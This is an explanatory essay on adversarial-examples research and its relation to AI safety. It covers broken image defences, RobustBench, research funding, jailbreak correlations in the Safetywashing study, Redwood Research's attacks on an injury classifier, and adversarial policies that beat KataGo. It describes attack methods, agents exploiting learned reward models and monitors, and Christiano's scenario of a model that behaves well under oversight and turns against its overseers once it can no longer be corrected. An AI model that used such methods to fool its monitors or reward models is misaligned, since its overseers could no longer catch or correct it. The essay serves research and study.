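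To show what weaker work looked like, Carlini played a recording of himself breaking a recent defence from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary images. When he ran the developers' own attack on a subset of the images, accuracy rose to 100% instead of falling. He reasoned that following the gradient in the opposite direction should hurt the classifier, so he changed one character in the attack code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

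The talk almost certainly took place in 2024, because Carlini said that the defence had appeared at the conference earlier that year and that four years had passed since AutoAttack's publication. He didn't name the defence, but it was probably SABRE, which the conference accepted for 2024. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes how he reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0% by correcting one line of the evaluation code. Its developers then released three revised versions, and he broke each with a similarly small change, the last time by adding a minus sign.

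The demonstration shows that reviewers at a leading conference could still miss an obvious warning sign six years after researchers published lists of such signs. Carlini offered the leaderboard as separate evidence of how good the best defences are, which the demonstration doesn't show.

"Plateau" is a fair description of the scores available in early 2024. In the copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website, the best new entries were:

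| Year | Best new entry |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024, first months | 69.71% |

The claim looks too strong for this period once the two later records are included. The best score rose by 9.4 points between October 2020 and June 2024, which eliminated more than a quarter of the remaining errors. But progress slowed to about 2.6 points a year, from about 6.6 points a year between the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues and the first leaderboard, and it required far more data and computing.

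No one has set a new record in the two years since then, which fits Carlini's description better. But many researchers had moved on to language models, so the lack of new records may partly reflect a loss of interest.

Carlini also said any five-year-old could solve the problem. That is true of his example, a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole, but the study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests it isn't true of every attacked image in the benchmark.

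### What the leaderboard rewarded

RobustBench made claims about defences easy to compare and check. Outsiders could test a new attack on more than 80 shared networks instead of the two that most papers had used. The leaderboard also made it fairly clear which ideas worked, since its best entries were variants of adversarial training. The developers of several top networks had also tested them with additional attacks, which gave scores less than half a point below AutoAttack's. This is some evidence that these networks didn't reach the top because of weaknesses in AutoAttack, though outsiders might have searched harder for stronger attacks.

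The larger problem is that the leaderboard rewarded only robustness to changes within a set limit. That limit doesn't describe any known attacker, as Gilmer and colleagues had argued, and Croce and colleagues warned that a good score didn't guarantee safety in real use. Developers could climb the ranking by using more data and computing power without making a network more robust to other attacks. The leaderboard also excluded some defenses, such as detectors that used randomness, so work on them couldn't improve anyone's position.

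The ranking also made it easy to overlook that defended networks are less accurate on unaltered images. RobustBench reports each network's accuracy on these images, but doesn't compare it with that of the best ordinary network. Bunzel found that the defended networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. MeanSparse correctly labels 93.6% of unaltered photographs, while the best ordinary classifier correctly labels 99.5%, so MeanSparse makes about thirteen times as many mistakes when there is no attack.

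Carlini (2024) observed in *Making Adversarial ML Practical* that the largest models did not use adversarial training, and that a decade of research on attacks and defences had had little practical impact. Researchers still compete on the same measure. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% on CIFAR-10 for a low-compute form of adversarial training, 0.46 points (46 test images) above the best published method of that kind.

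One defence of this narrow focus is that it lets researchers measure progress at all. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini, 2025) describes robustness to bounded changes as still largely unsolved. But it recommends that scientific work on language models also start with small, formally defined problems. It argues that researchers who can't solve those have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

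That argument depends on the formal problem being an easier version of the one that matters. The formal problem may be harder in some respects, because a classifier has to label every attacked image correctly, whereas a safety measure may only need to prevent one kind of behaviour. Carlini himself advised alignment researchers not to define their problem so broadly that they would have to solve adversarial examples first.

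Carlini also argued that people worried about misalignment should care about attacks, because if someone deliberately trying to make a model deceive its users can't do so, the model won't start deceiving them by chance. This is sound if the attacker searches thoroughly, but Carlini could think of no formula to guide a search for inputs that make a model give dangerous instructions. He said he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, and doubted that anyone could do this for a language model.

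## Growth of the field, and its funding as AI safety research

Research on adversarial examples grew from a specialist subject in 2013 into a field with more than ten thousand papers by 2025. Google, the US military and a philanthropic funder supported it for different reasons, and only the philanthropic funder did so as part of a programme on risks from advanced AI.

### Counting the papers

Carlini's public list of papers on adversarial examples is the best record of the field's size. His reading guide, which he last updated in November 2019, put the list at more than 1,000 papers (Carlini, 2018). The list had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

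In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini told alignment researchers that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on "one small problem", classifying slightly altered images. The figure probably overstates the effort on that problem, because Carlini described his list of papers as unfiltered and it covered adversarial examples in general.

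A group at Waseda University has continued Carlini's list, using a classifier trained on his entries to pick out new papers. The group counted 2,806 papers between mid-September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about 240 a month. It keeps any paper that the classifier scores at 40% or higher, so some entries may not belong. The August 2026 papers include work on malware, face recognition, jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data used to train a model. The totals show that many people still study attacks on machine learning, but not how many still work on small changes to images.

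### Competitions and a military programme

Google Brain organised a competition at the 2017 NIPS conference, a leading machine learning meeting now called NeurIPS. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) write in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that it was meant to speed up research on adversarial examples and robustness. Some teams submitted attacks and others defences, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 images.

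*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) reports that its defence came first among 107 teams in a competition and faced 156 attacks. The developers trained networks on images from 14 kinds of attack to remove adversarial noise from a picture before classification.

The organisers scored each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks, which is a poor measure of security because a real attacker would use whichever attack worked best. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that the winning defence was very robust on average, but its accuracy fell as low as 11.8% on some attacks. The attackers also couldn't query the defences or see their parameters. The next year's competition, described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), let attacks observe a model's decisions on a limited number of inputs and search for the smallest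 change that fooled that model.

In 2019, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) called attacks on machine learning an "acute safety challenge" and gave the usual example of a car that misreads an altered stop sign. It used "safety" to mean preventing accidents caused by attackers, not by a model's own aims. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) reported that DARPA also thought the field had become "increasingly pessimistic" about finding defences.

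GARD paid for work at several universities and companies. Researchers at the University of Maryland received $3.1 million, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. Intel and Georgia Tech led another team on a four-year, multimillion-dollar project.

DARPA shared some of Gilmer and colleagues' doubts about the standard rules. In *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception*, DARPA complained that researchers often tested robustness with simplistic measures that might not be relevant to security. Its GARD programme therefore tested defences in specific scenarios, on a platform called Armory. DARPA (2021) released Armory publicly, along with datasets and other tools. The field also gained a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, SaTML.

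### Links with alignment research

No published study seems to have measured how often papers on adversarial robustness and papers on alignment cite each other, although other aspects of the literature have been studied.

Some surveys of AI safety research include adversarial examples in their definition of the field. *AI safety* (2020) searched for papers on a list of safety topics that included "adversarial examples" alongside value alignment and reward hacking. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found growth in AI safety papers since 2016 and a strong emphasis on adversarial attacks, judging by the words in titles and abstracts. These results depend on what the researchers counted as safety, and they don't show that people working on different topics read each other's papers.

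*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used a network analysis of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to examine links between groups of researchers. It found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly worked within their own groups, but it did not report a separate figure for robustness and alignment.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) provides a little evidence on whether testing habits have spread. Its pilot study of ten papers checked, among other things, whether each paper tested the worst case. All four papers on robustness or red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's bad behaviour, did so. None of the other six did; four were about training models on human ratings of their answers, and two were about how networks compute their outputs.

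The first result is unsurprising, since those four papers were about adversarial testing. The second is more informative, but it is based on only six papers. If 39% of all such papers tested the worst case, a random sample of six would include none that did about 5% of the time. One person also coded all the papers.

### The 2021 grants

In 2021, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, used its programme on risks from advanced AI to support research on adversarial robustness at six universities, with each grant lasting three years:

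| University | Researcher | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIT | Aleksander Mądry | $1,430,000 |
| Washington | Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 |
| Stanford | Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Zico Kolter | $330,000 |
| Berkeley | Dawn Song | $330,000 |
| Southern California | Robin Jia | $320,000 |

The six grants total about $3.47 million, only slightly more than DARPA's award to Maryland alone. More than 70% of the money went to Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras, who wrote the 2017 paper that made adversarial training the standard defence with two others. Kolter had helped prove the guarantee for randomised smoothing. Open Philanthropy was therefore mostly funding established leaders of research on bounded perturbations, although it described the Washington and Stanford grants as support for early-career research.

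The published rationale for the grants is short. Open Philanthropy said it was supporting Mądry's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", and used the same phrase for the other five grants. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* adds one more research subject, how well models handle inputs unlike their training data.

Open Philanthropy did not explain on any of its grant pages how robustness would improve safety. It may have expected the defences to be useful, hoped that the researchers would develop methods for finding rare failures, or wanted to interest them in alignment. Each aim would need a different measure of success. For example, a training method that raised robust accuracy by five points might count as a useful defence but do nothing to interest researchers in alignment.

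It is also hard to say what the grants produced, because the grant pages don't list results. Two recipients worked on language models while grants of this length would still have been running. Schmidt co-wrote the 2023 paper "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?", according to Carlini. Kolter co-wrote another paper that year on attacks against aligned language models, which appears in the reading list *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. Neither source connects these papers to the grants. Language models had become a major subject by then, so both researchers might have studied them without the grants.

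Open Philanthropy continued its funding in at least one case. It first supported Aditi Raghunathan's work in August 2021 and later gave Carnegie Mellon $343,235 over three years for her research on adversarial examples. The announcement of the later grant again lists the research under risks from advanced AI, but omits the phrase about improving AI safety.

### Research problems and real threats

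Catherine Olsson investigated the grants to Kolter and Tsipras for Open Philanthropy, and worked with Daniel Dewey on those to Mądry and Song. Two years earlier, in March 2019, she had discussed why anyone should care about adversarial examples in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (Olsson, 2019). She argued that people should distinguish unsolved research problems from real-world threats. In her view, machine learning experts usually understood the difference, but journalists and policymakers often missed it.

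The panda image that a classifier labels as a gibbon puts nobody in danger, but it illustrates an unsolved research problem, since researchers don't know how to make a network classify images the way people do. A real threat requires an attacker with something to gain and a practical way to attack. Under this distinction, the 2018 objection by Gilmer and colleagues applies only to claims about real threats.

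Olsson noticed a similar confusion about agent foundations, a theoretical branch of alignment research that studies idealised agents. Researchers there also found it hard to explain why they worked on simplified puzzles that didn't describe any actual system. She wasn't trying to settle which work on adversarial examples would be valuable in the long run. Her distinction shows that research can be worthwhile without a realistic attacker, but a funder concerned about misalignment needs a further reason to choose this unsolved problem over others.

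One reader of Olsson's post pointed out that many papers study imperceptible changes without explaining why, and suggested that researchers might present a research problem as a real-world one to get a paper accepted.

### The case for calling it safety research

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, tried to supply such a reason. They divided safety research into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety (the wider setting in which people use a system). Other work, including *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), adopted this division. Because it treats robustness and alignment as separate areas, calling work on adversarial examples "safety research" doesn't by itself mean that the work has anything to do with misalignment.

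Hendrycks and colleagues make the connection in their discussion of alignment. As with the cleaning robot, an agent trained to get high scores from a neural network has an incentive to exploit that network's errors. They recommend making learned reward functions adversarially robust and testing them regularly for loopholes.

The argument supports robustness research in general more than it supports the work most of the field was doing. An agent looking for a high score isn't limited to small changes to an example a person has already labelled. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that simplified problems help research progress, but warned against focusing too heavily on small norm-bounded changes. They wanted more work on visible changes, attacks the developer doesn't know about in advance, and attackers who can query a system but can't see inside it. They also suggested that training a model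 to withstand the worst case might help it cope with unusual events that nobody planned.

*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* extends the argument beyond reward functions. Most proposals for aligning a powerful model rely on other models to help train or check it, and the main model may learn to exploit any weaknesses in those helpers. A monitor that flags dangerous actions, for instance, is useless if the main model can find dangerous actions that the monitor misses. Yet the piece rates adversarial robustness poorly as a place for additional effort, because it already gets a lot of attention and has seen only modest progress. Robustness could therefore be a poor use of additional safety funding even if alignment requires it.

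### The sceptics' objections

Sceptics on alignment forums doubted that adversarial examples had much to do with a model gaming its objective. They argued that an agent chooses actions because they score well, so it might accidentally choose one whose score is wrong, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for inputs on which the model fails. On this view, the two problems are alike only in that models do badly on some inputs.

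This underestimates the effect of choosing the highest score. Suppose an agent can take any of 1,000 actions, each with a true value of zero, and the scoring network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The action with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2 on average. Picking the maximum selects for errors even if the agent isn't looking for them. The sceptics are right, however, that these errors need not resemble a faint pattern added to a photograph.

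They also objected that the problem may be too broad to solve. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate, an attacker has one that is 99.9% accurate, and the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree, the less accurate one will be wrong about ten times out of eleven. The attacker can therefore find errors by looking for disagreements, and the only complete defence is to make no mistakes. This objection relies on the broad definition of an adversarial example. If attacks are confined to a norm ball, a classifier could in principle resist every attack on the images it already gets right, even though it still makes ordinary mistakes.

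One sceptic proposed a measure closer to alignment. A program would receive examples, some of them misleading, of how good various choices are, and would then have to choose in unfamiliar circumstances. Most of the choices would be harmful, but the program could decline to act and score zero. The test would reward the program for recognising when it didn't know enough to act safely, an ability that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure.

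### Drawing researchers towards alignment

Another defence of the field is that it interested mainstream machine learning researchers in safety, whether or not its technical results carried over. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which Hendrycks co-wrote, lists "field-building through creating a metric" among the benefits of the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. A common measure gave researchers a clear way to work on a safety problem, even if they had no interest in philosophical arguments about advanced AI.

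Carlini's career partly fits this account. He became known for breaking defences for image classifiers, co-wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", and later spoke to alignment researchers. But he introduced himself there as a computer security person who was probably "one of the least knowledgeable people about alignment in this room".

A few cases like his can't show how large the effect was. Nobody seems to have counted how many robustness researchers moved into alignment, or estimated how many would have done so without the work on adversarial examples. The growth of the field is also weak evidence, because researchers could write thousands of papers on bounded perturbations without thinking about misalignment. The metric made the subject accessible partly because they could use it without doing so.

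### Correlations with general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether some safety tests only measure how capable a model is. If so, a developer could improve its score by building a larger model and advertise this as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

They compared chat models using this procedure:

1. Collect each model's scores on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics, common sense and medical questions, and put them on a common scale.
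2. Find the weighted combination of these scores that varies most from model to model, and use it as a single measure of ability. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. Rank the models by this measure and by a safety test, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree.

The last step uses the Spearman correlation. For n models, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, it is:

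correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For example, suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four models' places differ by one between the two rankings, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100%, and opposite rankings give −100%. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low. For image classifiers, they measured ability by accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

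They found very different results for different kinds of robustness test:

| Robustness test | Correlation with ability |
| --- | --- |
| ANLI: reasoning questions chosen to fool earlier language models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE: language questions with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++: similar questions with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
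| TAP: jailbreaks written by another language model | −42.8% |
| GCG: jailbreaks found using gradients | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A: unaltered photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| Projected gradient descent on ImageNet, ε = 8/255 | −41.8% |

ImageNet-A measures almost the same thing as ordinary accuracy. AdvGLUE's changes to its source questions also did little to separate robustness from ability, since scores on the original questions had a 61.7% correlation with ability. Models have improved on these tests as they have become more capable, so researchers who want to make a distinct contribution to safety should probably work on something else.

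Tests of robustness to bounded perturbations did much better by this standard. Among 63 adversarially trained image classifiers, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less robust to projected gradient descent. This counts against the idea that small perturbations will stop mattering as models improve, although it is weak evidence about systems far beyond those tested. Higher ordinary accuracy doesn't bring this kind of robustness, but more computing can still help, since developers reached the top of RobustBench by using more of it for adversarial training. By contrast, MT-Bench, a common test of how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with general ability, although people usually class it as an alignment test.

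The jailbreak results are harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed sets of adversarial questions are more open to safetywashing than attacks that adapt to the model. But their three jailbreak tests all used attacks prepared in advance on other models, so none was fully adaptive. A weak model might also resist a complicated jailbreak only because it can't follow the instructions, which would make weaker models look safer.

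A low correlation with general ability shows that a test measures something else, but Ren and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the test is any good. They also warn that researchers may describe work on capabilities as safety research to appeal to grantmakers. That criticism doesn't fit adversarial training very well, because a classifier trained this way is usually less accurate on ordinary images and takes more computation to train. Robustness is distinct from general ability, but the doubt about the 2021 grants is whether it has any bearing on a model's goals.

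## Redwood Research's attempt to remove rare failures from a text filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to use adversarial training on a task closer to alignment than labelling photographs. Its researchers trained a filter to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt. They hoped the filter would never, as far as they could tell, let one through. The idea came from Paul Christiano, who had also helped design the contest to tell birds from bicycles.

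### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano divides the alignment problem according to how much damage a few decisions can do. In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions can't do much harm, so developers need to care only about a model's average behaviour over a long period. If the model starts making bad decisions, they can correct it by training on those decisions before the harm adds up. In a high-stakes setting, one decision can cause a catastrophe, and retraining the model afterwards is too late to prevent it.

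He also gave the low-stakes goal a formula. Suppose a model makes T decisions, each of which can change the value of the outcome by at most ρ, and it makes k decisions before developers can train it on new data. The outcome should then fall short of what an aligned model would have achieved by no more than roughly:

ρ × k × √T

For example, suppose T is a million and k is 1. If one decision can lose at most a millionth of everything at stake, the shortfall is about 0.1% of the total. But if one decision can lose everything, the formula allows a shortfall of 1,000 times the total, so it guarantees nothing. Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simpler learning problems but usually not for neural networks, though Christiano thinks it is reasonable to expect something similar.

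Even in a low-stakes setting, where no single decision matters much, a model could do great harm through thousands of small steps that nobody understands, so developers need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones. In a high-stakes setting, the model must also never fail badly, even on inputs unlike any in its training.

In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, Christiano describes the danger as a model that behaves well while people are in control and acts against them once they can no longer correct it. One remedy is to run the model on many simulated inputs that resemble such situations. If it tries something terrible in a simulation, its developers can correct it before it causes harm.

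### Christiano's proposal for the worst case

Christiano had set out the general problem in 2018. He limited it to what he called malign failures, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal. In a benign failure, the model meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly, perhaps to an attacker's advantage. Benign failures can be serious, but he thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. Most errors by image classifiers are benign, so his goal was in one way more modest than that of researchers trying to prevent those errors.

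Christiano proposed using adversarial training, verification and transparency. In his version of adversarial training, the adversary searches for inputs that would cause a catastrophe. It has to find every way the model can fail, because a single missed failure could be catastrophic. He illustrated the problem by supposing that it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. Twelve days of searching would then find about 20 failures, but a system in use for a million times as long would run into about 20 more. He suggested making the search easier, for example by letting the adversary alter the model's internal states, which might expose failures that it couldn't trigger with any input.

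Verification means proving that no input leads to bad behaviour. It requires a formal specification of bad behaviour, and nobody has one for "catastrophe". Image researchers avoided this problem by requiring the label to stay the same inside a norm ball. Christiano suggested training a slow, trusted model of a human overseer and using it as the specification. One reader objected that most verification methods require checking the specification very often, which would be slow with such an overseer. Christiano replied that the extra computation might be small if the safety property was easy to satisfy compared with the model's main task.

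Transparency means examining a model's internals for signs of how it might fail. Christiano argued that a malign failure takes skill, and that training develops skill only in the parts of a model that are used during training. Whatever would cause the failure should therefore be active on ordinary training data, where researchers can look for it. But if developers repeatedly train away the failures they can understand, they may be left with failures they can't understand.

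Christiano offered these as research directions and said that if nobody could solve the problem, there would be serious doubt about whether machine learning systems could be aligned.

### The injury filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested the first of these methods. They assumed that developers can recognise a catastrophe when they examine an output closely, but can't examine every output. People might check tens of thousands of outputs during training, for instance, but not hundreds of millions once the system is in use.

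Redwood's system contained two language models. The generator took three sentences of a story and produced a fourth. The classifier, which had 304 million parameters, then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced a physical injury to any character. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system rejected the sentence and generated another. Redwood called it a catastrophe if the classifier let an injury through.

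The researchers deliberately chose a task that only people could judge. In the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that real alignment problems will also lack a formal definition of failure. Researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to use it far more often than anyone could consult a human overseer.

The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, each consisting of a prompt and a continuation. Most of the stories were fan fiction about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, because the team had accidentally sorted its sources alphabetically before choosing some. The researchers then attacked the classifier in three ways:

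1. Contractors wrote stories in which someone got hurt. They could see the classifier's estimate as they typed, and could submit a story once the estimate fell below 5%.
2. GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI, paraphrased these stories. The researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted and had people check them for injuries.
3. Contractors rewrote violent stories with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's estimate, and when a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements in order of how much they lowered the estimate.

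The three attacks produced 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training snippets. After each round, the team trained a new classifier on everything it had collected, removing an equal number of ordinary snippets to keep the amount of training data constant.

### A strict threshold did most of the work

A filter can prevent every failure by rejecting everything, so the researchers also measured the quality of the stories. Contractors compared sentences from the filtered and unfiltered generator, and a 50% preference for the filtered sentences would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that the preference stayed above 48%. At that threshold, the system rejected any sentence to which the classifier assigned a chance of injury of about 0.2% or more. In the final comparison, contractors preferred the filtered sentences just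 over 49% of the time, although the classifiers wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets.

Filan suggested that the filter could be this strict with little loss of quality because a story can continue in many equally good ways, whereas a Go player may have only a few good moves. Ziegler agreed that such a low threshold would probably reduce quality more on other tasks.

To measure failures on ordinary inputs, the researchers collected 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The baseline classifier missed two of these, and the classifiers from the three rounds of adversarial training missed three, two and two. Adversarial training therefore made no measurable difference to reliability on ordinary inputs, nearly all of which came from ordinary training and a strict threshold. But the test couldn't have detected a moderate improvement, since two misses are compatible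 with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 100,000 snippets.

One reader recommended choosing a task in which false alarms matter as much as missed injuries. Developers then couldn't rely on a very low threshold, and errors would be common enough for them to see which training methods worked. Ziegler thought this might have been wise, but pointed out that the classifiers didn't differ much at noticeably higher thresholds either.

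A test on random snippets can also understate how often the whole system fails, because the system keeps drawing sentences until the classifier accepts one. Suppose 80% of the sentences drawn for a violent prompt contain an injury, and the classifier accepts 1% of these and half of the harmless ones. Each draw then has a 0.8% chance of being injurious and accepted and a 10% chance of being harmless and accepted, so about 7% of the system's outputs for that prompt would contain an injury. The researchers corrected for this effect and estimated that injuries occurred in 0.003% of filtered outputs with the baseline classifier and 0.002% with the final one, with wide margins of error.

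### Twice as long to find a failure

Adversarial training did make deliberate attacks harder. This is how long contractors took on average to find a failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

In an eight-hour day, a contractor with the tool would find about 18 failures instead of 37, so each failure took about twice as long to find. One reader, who had hoped the project would make failures impossible for an unassisted person to find, concluded that these methods hadn't substantially increased robustness. Making failures take a thousand times as long to find would require ten such doublings, and the first was probably the easiest.

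The results support deliberately searching for failures more strongly than they support training on the failures found. The team estimated that finding one failure of the baseline classifier by labelling random snippets would cost about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8. The tool reduced the contractors' time by only 35% to 41%, so nearly all of the saving came from having people look for failures deliberately.

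Some evidence also suggested that training had repaired old weaknesses without creating new ones. The final classifier resisted most of the attacks designed for earlier versions, while attacks designed for the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In the worst of ten examples that fooled the baseline, a character had lost a hand. In the worst of ten that fooled the final classifier, a woman in the afterlife saw her father, which implied that he had died. But a single researcher rated these examples, and contractors tended to submit borderline cases. When members of the research team used the same tool, they found more direct injuries.

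### What the project kept from image robustness

Redwood took adversarial training from image research but used a weaker form. Mądry and colleagues computed new attacks against the current network at every update, whereas Redwood's classifiers learned from fixed collections of examples. While contractors were using the tool, the team updated the target classifier only once, so the contractors could keep repeating tricks that worked.

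The project dropped the usual requirement that an adversarial example stay within a small distance of an existing input (the "norm ball"), because a catastrophe could occur on any input. Contractors could change a story as much as they liked or write a new one. One reader who spent a couple of hours on the paper and related posts kept having to remember that "adversarial example" didn't mean a slightly changed input.

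Without a norm ball, the researchers couldn't assume that an altered story kept the original's label, which made gradients much less useful. An automated attack might lower the classifier's estimate of injury by removing the injury from the story, and only a person could tell whether it had. Ziegler told Filan that a model able to make this judgement reliably should have been the classifier. The team tried several automated attacks but relied mainly on people, and used gradients only to highlight words in the contractors' tool.

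The researchers also set no formal limit on the attacker, so they couldn't calculate robust accuracy and instead measured how long an attack took. That time depends on who is attacking and what they are trying to find. The average for contractors paid to find any failure may be a poor guide to how long a more skilled attacker would need.

### The team's second thoughts

Ziegler gave a more critical account in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), which he posted under the name dmz. He wrote that the team had fallen well short of its goal and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. A colleague had since taken about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool to produce a story in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough for the filter to accept the story.

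The classifier hadn't learned much from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it judged more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites to be safe, although people had labelled most of them injurious. Ziegler blamed this partly on using small models. He also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style, which wouldn't help against other attacks.

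Critics found the failure unsurprising because hundreds of researchers had tried for almost a decade to solve a similar problem for images, without success. A member of the project thought that text classifiers trained on failures found by people were a fairer comparison. He had tried only one, a sentiment classifier from Meta, and his informal impression was that it was much less robust than Redwood's. Ziegler didn't regard the project as good evidence against adversarial training, because poor design choices could explain the results.

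The project's design limits what it can show about misalignment. The classifier failed when it didn't understand that a sentence described an injury, so its failures were benign in Christiano's sense. A larger model would probably have made fewer of these mistakes, but researchers wouldn't have learned much about alignment from the improvement. Christiano acknowledged that the classifier was making honest mistakes rather than waiting for an opportunity to do harm, but he thought this made the project perhaps half as useful, rather than a hundredth as useful.

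Ziegler proposed training the generator itself and counting an injury as a failure only if the generator described it vividly. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and a model that did fail would have the knowledge it needed to avoid failing. Trying this would have meant starting almost from scratch, so the team moved to simpler tasks in which a computer could check for failures.

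## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Redwood's classifier was a small model that often misunderstood the stories it read, so more capable systems might still be robust without special effort. Programs that play the board game Go are a good test of this possibility because the best ones are far stronger than any human. They also allow researchers to test whether defences work when attacks aren't confined to a norm ball, since an attacker may play any legal move. The rules of Go determine who won, so people don't need to judge whether an attack succeeded, as they did in Redwood's work.

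Go should also favour the defender. An attacker can choose from at most a few hundred moves each turn, and a program that learns by playing against itself always trains against an opponent that is trying to win.

### Training a player to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning from a position. The search then explores possible continuations, one position at a time. Go programmers call each step a visit, and KataGo plays better with more visits per move.

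KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers instead trained their attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position, but they didn't use its parameters or gradients, so the attack required less access than a white-box attack.

The attacker began with random parameters and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength. The researchers therefore started it against early versions of KataGo, saved partway through training, and moved it to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough. Once the attacker could beat the latest network, they gradually increased the number of search visits KataGo used per move.

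### The objection about scoring

An early version of the attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, since a game of Go ends when both players pass. It secured one corner and scattered some stones across the much larger area that KataGo controlled. When KataGo passed, the attacker passed too and won on points, because the computer scoring rules gave KataGo nothing for an area that still contained enemy stones.

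Human players would normally have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, which would have made KataGo the winner. Some people suggested that KataGo had passed because it was following this human convention. Wang and colleagues replied that they had turned off its optional features for human-style play, and that it had lost under rules it had trained on. This answers the objection that the setup was unfair, but the weakness was still shallow, since KataGo could defeat this attack by searching only 32 positions, according to *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*.

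The researchers answered the objection more convincingly with a second attack. They changed KataGo's code so that it couldn't pass while the result was still open, and the passing attack then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a new attacker against this version. The new attacker won by capturing a large group of stones, which would also decide the game under human scoring.

### A ring of stones

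In Go, connected stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attack, which the researchers call cyclic, leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save it by capturing the small group inside, as an amateur would. But for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

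The attacker had these results against KataGo without the rule on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helps against the attack, but it isn't a practical defence, since 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Only 50 games were played at that depth, so the attack's true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

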